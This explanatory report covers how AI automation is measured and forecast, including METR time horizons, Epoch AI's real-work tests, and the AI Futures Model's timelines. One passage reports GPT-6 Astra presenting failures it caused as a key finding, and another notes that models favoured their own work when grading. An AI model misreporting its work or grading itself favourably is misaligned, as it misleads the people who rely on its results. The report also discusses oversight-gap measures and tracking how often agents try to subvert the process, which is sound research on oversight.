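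METR (2026) saw a similar split when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

To look for evidence that benchmark scores predict performance on real work, Epoch AI gave models tasks that its own staff do. The first results, published in October 2026, covered six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI graded the models by the standards it applies to its employees, and a score of 100% meant that it would be fine to hand the task over to AI.

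In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. They warn that this doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements. They say they would have rejected or sent back the output on every task if a person had submitted it.

One of Astra's errors shows how serious the missing 35% can be. In a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then wrongly presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

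The researchers removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the average score understate how much of Epoch AI's work models can do.

In November, Hong published results for six more models, including the newly released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the standard for employees on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is another reason to be wary of AI graders.

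GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). ECI scores matched real-work results more closely in October, when the two leading models were tied on real work and had similar scores. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee put GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

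The 17-point gap is probably real for work like Epoch AI's, though it could be partly luck. If the difference between the two models typically varied by 25 points from task to task, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, less than half the gap.

A benchmark result may not hold for other kinds of work. Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, though they found it bad at software engineering. Models that tie on ECI overall can also have different strengths. In Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on the mathematics version of ECI but was three points behind Fable 5.1 on the software engineering version.

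### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, reports a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He used ECI scores to estimate the time horizons that METR's method would give for models used inside OpenAI and Google, then compared them with data the companies had published about their employees' use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as the horizon in Google's.

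Faisal reports internal time horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark estimates would then be about nine hours and six hours, respectively.

In a post two days before METR's November report, OpenAI also said that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. Newsroom America says that people disagree about what this gap means.

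The exact size of the gap depends on the benchmark figure. Naam also estimates that the best model on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. The ratio for OpenAI implies an internal horizon of 12 minutes, not 16. But METR's highest figure in November was about 27 hours at *50%* success, and on METR's curves the 80% horizon is usually much shorter. It was about a tenth of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, and a slope of 0.86 would make it a fifth. The best public model's 80% horizon would then be about three to five hours, or 10 to 36 times the internal figures. The ratios of 133 and 177 therefore look far too high, while 33 and 41 are only somewhat high.

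Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections:

- **ECI may be the wrong measure.** The calculation above supports this objection, but a gap of at least tenfold remains without ECI.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead.** Naam has little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. Fable 5.2's lead in Epoch AI's study gives this some plausibility, though even Fable 5.2 didn't meet the standard on any task.
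- **Some of the employees' tasks may have been impossible.** A few impossible tasks can shorten an 80% horizon dramatically. Take a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success and a slope of 0.86, whose 80% horizon is 24 minutes. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon would fall to 11 minutes.

Impossible tasks would have to make up about 19% of all tasks to explain a 33-fold gap by themselves. That seems high, but employees sometimes ask for things nobody could deliver. Comparing 50% horizons would help, because the same 19% would shorten those horizons by less than half.

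The way the companies time tasks could also affect the horizons they measure. METR times people who are new to a project. If OpenAI and Google instead use the time their own employees would need, they will measure shorter horizons even if the models do equally well.

Naam's claim about growth may matter more than the size of the gap. METR's main defense of its chart is that the trend can be right even if the horizons are too long for real work. Naam argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends predict. If that continues, the trend would be wrong for real work too, and METR's defense would fail.

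The gap between benchmark tasks and company work is well supported, but the evidence that it is widening is weak. Faisal summarizes Naam as saying that the gap has roughly tripled since June. At METR's recent pace, a horizon grows only 2.2-fold in four months. Since OpenAI's internal horizon also grew, the gap could have tripled only if it was measured against a benchmark or forecast that rises faster than METR's measurements. Four months of data from one company is also very little for estimating a trend.

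### Why a model that can do the tasks may not do the job

A model that does real tasks well may still be unable to do a whole job, because errors accumulate. At 95% reliability per step, it completes 20 steps correctly only 36% of the time. A person who checks each step and catches four out of five errors can raise that to 82%, but the job still requires a person.

Whether the help is worthwhile depends on how long checking takes. Suppose a person needs T hours to do a project alone and v hours to check the AI's version, which is acceptable with probability p and useless otherwise. Then:

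expected time with AI = v + (1 − p)T

Using the AI saves time only if checking its work takes less time than its success rate multiplied by the time the project would take without it. For a 29-hour project, checking must take less than 4.7 hours at Fable 5's success rate of 16.1%, or less than 12 hours at Fable 5.2's 41.3%. This calculation would understate the AI's value if failed attempts were partly useful, and overstate it if the checker missed errors.

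The steps that people still do also limit the speed of the whole job. If AI takes over a fraction f of the working time and does that part s times as fast, the overall speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does 80% of a 40-hour job ten times as fast, the job takes 11.2 hours, a speed-up of 3.6 times. Even if the AI's part took no time, the remaining eight hours would limit the speed-up to 5 times. Doubling the model's time horizon raises this limit only if the model can then take over some of those eight hours.

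For many jobs, f is much lower than 80%. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer, but adds that using a computer is only one of many tasks in most jobs.

Brand and Burnham expect that even models with top scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would change jobs more than eliminate them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time planning, delegating and checking. The tests can't measure how well a model would handle the planning, delegating and checking, because each task has one set of instructions and one submission, with no chance to ask the client a question halfway through, as a freelancer could.

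### Measuring automation directly

Benchmarks measure automation indirectly, but AI companies could measure it directly in their own research. Those measurements would provide the evidence needed to apply definitions of AGI based on deployment. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures covering how much of the research AI does, how fast AI improves and whether people can keep control of the process.

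Companies could start keeping simple records now of how many researchers they employ, how those researchers divide their time, and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing, instead of labor. A company that spends $6 billion on computing and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%. If AI replaced half of the researchers and the company spent the savings on computing, the share would rise to 87.5%.

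Each of these measures can change for reasons other than automation. Higher chip prices would also raise the capital share. The number of researchers might even grow during automation, because a researcher who can direct many AI agents is more valuable to hire. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend using the measures together.

Randomized experiments can isolate a model's effect more clearly. In a pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours to improve the speed of a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

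This is better evidence about research work than two models' benchmark scores, because it includes the time people spend instructing and correcting the AI. But it covers a single task with an easily measured goal. If such tasks took up a quarter of a researcher's time and nothing else got faster, the researcher would work only about 1.13 times as fast overall. The experiment also compares two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with AI than without it.

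Other measures concern oversight. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. If AI agents make 1,000 changes a week that need careful review and staff properly review 700, the gap is 300. If the agents later make 3,000 such changes a week and staff properly review 1,200, oversight has increased, but the gap has grown to 1,800. To see whether this is happening, companies could record which high-stakes decisions they leave to AI, what their AI agents have permission to do, and how often the agents try to subvert the process. They could also recheck past work to see how many errors reviewers missed, though this would take the most effort.

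Companies may not want to publish such data, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment showed. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. Outsiders could estimate staff numbers and computing use from public sources, but they can't observe how researchers spend their time or how many errors they miss.

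## From a trend line to a date

AI companies rarely publish direct measurements of automation, so most forecasters still start from benchmark trends. To get a date, they need a trend, a threshold on the same scale, and a reason to think that AI past the threshold will have reached the milestone. If a time horizon is now H and doubles every d months, it will reach a threshold T after:

months = d × log₂(T / H)

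People accept the formula but disagree about its inputs and about whether reaching T would mean what the forecaster thinks it would.

### From 27 hours to a working year

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% horizon at 27 hours and the doubling time at 3.6 months. A working month of 167 hours is 2.6 doublings away, which would take about 9 months at the current pace, or 18 months if the doubling time returns to the seven months that METR first reported. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings away, which would take 22 or 43 months at those two rates.

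Many employers would want a success rate higher than 50%. On a typical METR curve (a slope of 0.86), the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours. Starting from there adds 2.3 doublings to every forecast:

| Threshold | Doublings needed | Date at 3.6 months | Date at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% success | 2.6 | September 2027 | Mid-2028 |
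| Working month, 80% success | 5.0 | May 2028 | October 2029 |
| Working year, 50% success | 6.2 | October 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Working year, 80% success | 8.5 | June 2029 | November 2031 |

For Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a tenth of the 50% horizon. If the same ratio holds for today's best model, the 80% dates come one more doubling time later.

In his January note for METR, Thomas Kwa wrote that on the original trend, AI would reach a time horizon of one working month in 2030. Even if progress slowed to the original pace tomorrow, the horizon would reach that length about two years sooner because of the fast growth since 2024.

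How far it is safe to extend such a line is a matter of judgment. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the long-run trend from 2019 would last about seven more years. The faster trend, which dates from about 2024, would last a little under three more, barely long enough to reach the June 2029 date in the table.

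### Where to put the threshold

A model with a one-year horizon on METR's self-contained tasks may not be able to replace a company's programmers, since most projects that take people months involve working with others. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager or with none. He says there is no right answer, because none of METR's tasks involve interacting with a person.

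Forecasters who use horizons to date the Automated Coder, the AI Futures Project's first milestone, tend to deal with this by setting the threshold very high. They hope that a model able to do enormous self-contained tasks could also cope with everything the tests leave out. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, wasn't sure whether the threshold should be a horizon of one month or 100 years at 80% success. One commenter on the project's post called even a three-year horizon "complete overkill." One month and 100 years are 10.2 doublings apart, which would take three years at the current pace and six at the older one.

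*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how such choices affect the forecast date. Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. On a plain exponential trend starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 70 minutes, these changes would bring the Automated Coder forward by about 25 months, about six from the lower threshold and the rest from the faster doubling. His actual median moved less, from late 2029 to mid-2028, because his model is more complicated.

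Unlike the doubling time, which came from data, the new threshold came from an impression of one model. By August, Lifland and colleagues doubted whether *any* finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder.

### Converting capability scores into hours

A forecaster can also start from a capability index and convert it into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues took the models that METR had measured, used about 60% of them to fit a line relating capability to the logarithm of the horizon, and tested the line on the rest. They got:

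time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

C is a model's score on the paper's capability scale, and the results only make sense if the horizon is in minutes. The formula is right to within about a third for these four models:

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | METR's original measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
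| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The line had an R² of 0.85. The median was 0.62 across the 18 single benchmarks that shared enough models with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, had a negative R², meaning it predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average every time. That is odd for a coding test and is probably due more to small samples than to SWE-bench itself.

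The formula also shows that the paper's footnote gives the correct doubling time and the main text does not. The best models gain 0.55 units a year, so the horizon doubles every 4.1 months. It would double every five months, as the main text says, only if they gained 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of the paper's confidence interval.

Ho and colleagues extend the trend to a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028 and convert this into a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). But their formula gives about 115,000 minutes, or 1,900 hours, for that capability. That is 48 working weeks of 40 hours, or 11 weeks of round-the-clock work, so "about a working year" is probably a better description of the forecast.

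The recomputed forecast has been close to METR's measurements so far. The same line gives a horizon of about 39 hours for November 2026, while METR measured 27 hours on its new tasks, so the forecast is about two months ahead of the measurement. The conversion also gives a current pace that matches METR's. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Lifland and colleagues estimate that the index is currently growing by 15 points a year, which implies a doubling time of 3.6 months.

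This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's own data. The longest horizons METR had measured at the time were a few hours, so a forecast of 1,900 hours extends the trend to horizons several hundred times longer. Another flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found, but among month-long tasks, would make horizons grow much faster, and an unusually steep stretch would slow their growth.

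### How the AI Futures Model works

A straight line leaves out the causes of progress, some of which will change. The AI Futures Project therefore built a simulation, the AI Futures Model, in which AI progress depends on computing, human labor and the AI's own contribution to research. It works roughly like this:

1. The simulation tracks "effective compute," which is the computing used to train the best models multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a company trains with three times as much computing and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute rises ninefold.
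2. It relates METR's horizons to effective compute and extends the relationship to the chosen threshold. This gives the effective compute needed for an Automated Coder.
3. On the way there, AI takes over a growing share of coding tasks, following an S-curve. Faster coding lets researchers run more experiments, though the supply of computing for experiments limits how many.
4. AI also gets better at "research taste," the skill of choosing what to try and learning from the results. The simulation assumes that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. When AI's taste matches that of the top human researcher, the simulation has reached the Superhuman AI Researcher.
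5. Better research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

As in any job, the tasks that people still have to do limit the gains from partial automation. Under the default settings described in the comments on the project's post, suppose AI can do a fraction f of coding tasks in unlimited amounts and programmers move to the rest. Total coding output then rises by a factor of:

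(1 − f)^(−1.5)

With half of the tasks automated, output rises 2.8-fold. Doubling a team doesn't double its speed, so the simulation takes the square root of that increase, which gives a speed-up of 1.7. With 90% automated, output rises 32-fold and the speed-up is 5.6.

Ideas also get harder to find. The growth rate of software efficiency, S, is research effort divided by S^β. If β is 0.5, a fourfold gain in efficiency doubles the effort needed to keep growing at the same rate. AI research can speed itself up through better taste alone only if taste improves fast enough to more than offset this growing difficulty. With the settings of Eli Lifland, another of the project's forecasters, that happened in 38% of simulations. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the one before.

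In December 2025, Kokotajlo's version of the simulation gave a median of 2029 for the Automated Coder, and he added a year out of caution. Lifland's version gave late 2030, which he moved to mid-2032, with a 10% chance by 2027 and a 10% chance of 2085 or later. Some of the settings are based on data, and the project describes the others as "intuitive guesses." To forecast Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the project also has to get from research ability to general ability, a step it calls very rough.

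### Why growth could be faster than exponential

The project's main argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that if AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon will be infinite. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so the real trend would have to rise faster than exponentially at some point. This argument doesn't depend on AI doing research.

Someone can accept this and still doubt that the trend is bending now. It could stay exponential for decades and then jump when researchers solve some particular problem. Kokotajlo concedes that a jump is possible, but says that a forecaster who doesn't know when it will come should spread its probability over many years, which produces a fairly smooth curve.

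The size of the bend matters enormously. If the next doubling takes d months and each one after that takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take:

months = d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

Starting from 27 hours and 3.6 months, small changes in r have these effects:

| Each doubling takes | Months to a working year | Months to 100 working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9) | 17 | 27 |
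| The same time (r = 1) | 22 | 46 |
| 10% more time than the last (r = 1.1) | 29 | 87 |

With r at 0.9, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months (3.6 ÷ 0.1). A 10% change in either direction shifts the date for the nearer threshold by several months and the date for the farther one by years.

The AI Futures Model has a setting of this kind, although it applies to effective compute instead of calendar time. Kwa points out that changing it can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data on what its value should be. Kokotajlo found that replacing his faster-than-exponential trend with an exponential one moved the forecast for the milestone from 2029 to 2034. With a four-month doubling time, the exponential version gave 2030.

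In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought the speed-up since 2024 was more likely the result of a rapid increase in reinforcement learning than the start of the bend, because other benchmarks had sped up too, and the argument about infinite horizons doesn't apply to them. He thought companies couldn't keep increasing reinforcement learning that quickly once it took most of their training compute.

### Forecasting from coding speed

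Because horizons make such a shaky threshold, Lifland and colleagues switched in August 2026 to relying mainly on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

months = d × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift is 2 today, doubles every five months, and must reach 20 for an Automated Coder. That takes 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If the right threshold is 32, the median in the full simulation, the date is only three and a half months later. The date would be much less certain with a threshold that could be anywhere between a month and 100 years.

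The uncertainty is now in the starting uplift, which is how much AI already speeds up work. A METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an Anthropic survey from April, employees' own estimates of the uplift averaged 4. They may well be overestimating, since an earlier METR study found that programmers thought AI was helping them more than it was. With Kokotajlo's other figures, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives 2030 and one of 4 gives September 2027.

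The project also tried extrapolating AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that his forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. But he chose the settings for all three, and a footnote acknowledges that the forecasters may have unconsciously favored settings that confirmed their existing views.

### The November 2026 update

On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward sharply, mainly because of METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. They then estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, using several methods:

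| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research speed-up per point of ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Sometime in 2027 |
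| Keep only AI Futures simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Keeping only the simulations that also had a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 gave a later date than February, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in those simulations than in the typical simulation with a 1.7-fold speed-up.

All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, with a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

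They also admit that their model had made the speed-up look very unlikely. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version gave a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November less than a 4% chance. They looked for the reason but reached no firm conclusions. The February 2027 date therefore comes from a small, extreme fraction of the simulations, and its makers think the model behind them is wrong somewhere.

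A forecaster who trusted the old model could doubt the measurement instead. Suppose METR would report a speed-up like this 60% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. If the forecaster had initially put the chance of a real speed-up at 4%, the report would raise it only to 20%. Lifland and colleagues treat the 1.7 as accurate, which is reasonable given that METR saw internal data and many of the model's settings were guesses. But METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. If AI accounted for the same 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be about 1.24.

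The six methods are also not independent, because several depend on METR's estimate and others use Anthropic's own reports. A mistake about Anthropic would shift most of the entries in the table.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks shorter forecasts are justified but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

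### Reasons to expect later dates

**Training compute may stop growing so fast**, because chip production, energy and investors' money are all limited. Ho and colleagues estimate that if training compute stayed fixed, better algorithms alone would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 now. By their conversion formula, the horizon would then double every 7.5 months, and a working-year horizon would arrive in late 2030 instead of 2028. Their 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, which corresponds to doubling times of 22 to 4.5 months, and it comes from only three families of Meta's LLaMA models.

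**Data may run short.** The AI Futures Model assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thinks modeling data separately would push his dates back a bit, especially if AI-written data proves a poor substitute. Kokotajlo finds two related obstacles especially plausible. Current AI needs far more examples than a person does, and it doesn't keep learning on the job. He suspects that companies could automate AI research without fixing either weakness, for example by training on the experience of all their deployed agents.

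**Experiments may be the bottleneck.** Even with an unlimited supply of perfect programmers, a company would have to wait for its experiments to run. The AI Futures Project gives a range of 2-fold to 201-fold for the resulting speed-up in research. At the low end, an Automated Coder would be useful but not revolutionary, and the Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive years later.

**Some skills are hard to train.** Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is difficult to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as when choosing a new research direction. Choosing a direction is a large part of research taste, and results on METR's judgment tasks suggest that models are still weak at this kind of work. However, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste.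 Those tasks had checkable answers, though, so they leave out the hardest cases.

**Real work is harder than the tests.** Naam found benchmark-based horizons 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. If that gap stays constant, it equals five doublings and would delay every date by 18 months at the current pace. If it keeps widening, as he believes, the delay would grow too. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap, with horizons on random tasks inside AI companies a half to a third as long as METR's, and reports no sign of rapid widening. A gap of that size would delay the dates by four to six months.

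Even a cautious model can produce fairly early dates. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) simplifies the AI Futures Model and makes deliberately conservative assumptions. If computing and algorithms keep improving at their February 2026 rates, its median forecast for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032. That is about five years later than the AI Futures Project's November forecast for a similar milestone, but 18 years earlier than the median expert's date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

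### How earlier forecasts turned out

Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts. Some very old ones have expired, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of AGI in 2010, which he later changed to 2040. Most of the useful record consists of forecasts about intermediate steps, which have both overestimated and underestimated progress.

The best-documented case of a forecast that ran too fast is AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025. In August 2025, commenters in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), compared it with the results so far. In the scenario, the best SWE-bench score reached 85% by the end of that month, but the actual best was about 75%. The scenario's faster-than-exponential curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes, and even Opus 4.6,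 released in February 2026, reached only 70 minutes.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the estimate to 75%. At 65%, something the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take about 31 months. They were grading their own work, but they counted the scenario as too fast on most measures. The estimated speed-up of AI research was among the measures furthest behind, which makes METR's November finding more surprising.

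ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments he had found fairly compelling, under which models might have had an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had a little over two hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later, so those arguments were wrong about the date but not by much.

Some forecasts seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. Ho and colleagues tested their method as of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, and found that a straight line would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Every model that set a new record after that was a reasoning model. METR's 2030 date for a working-month horizon also looks too late. In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought progress was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, but it has not slowed in the first year.

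In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend alone would have given less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up. She dropped the forecast in March because Opus 4.6 had already solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. But in November METR measured 27 hours on its new tasks, which is well within her original range.

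Forecasts can also change a lot without any news about AI. Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for a superhuman coder, a stronger version of the Automated Coder, by three to five years. The project attributes more of this change to better modeling than to new evidence. The largest correction, which accounted for about two years, was to its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could fully automate coding. Part of the original error came from a bug in the code.
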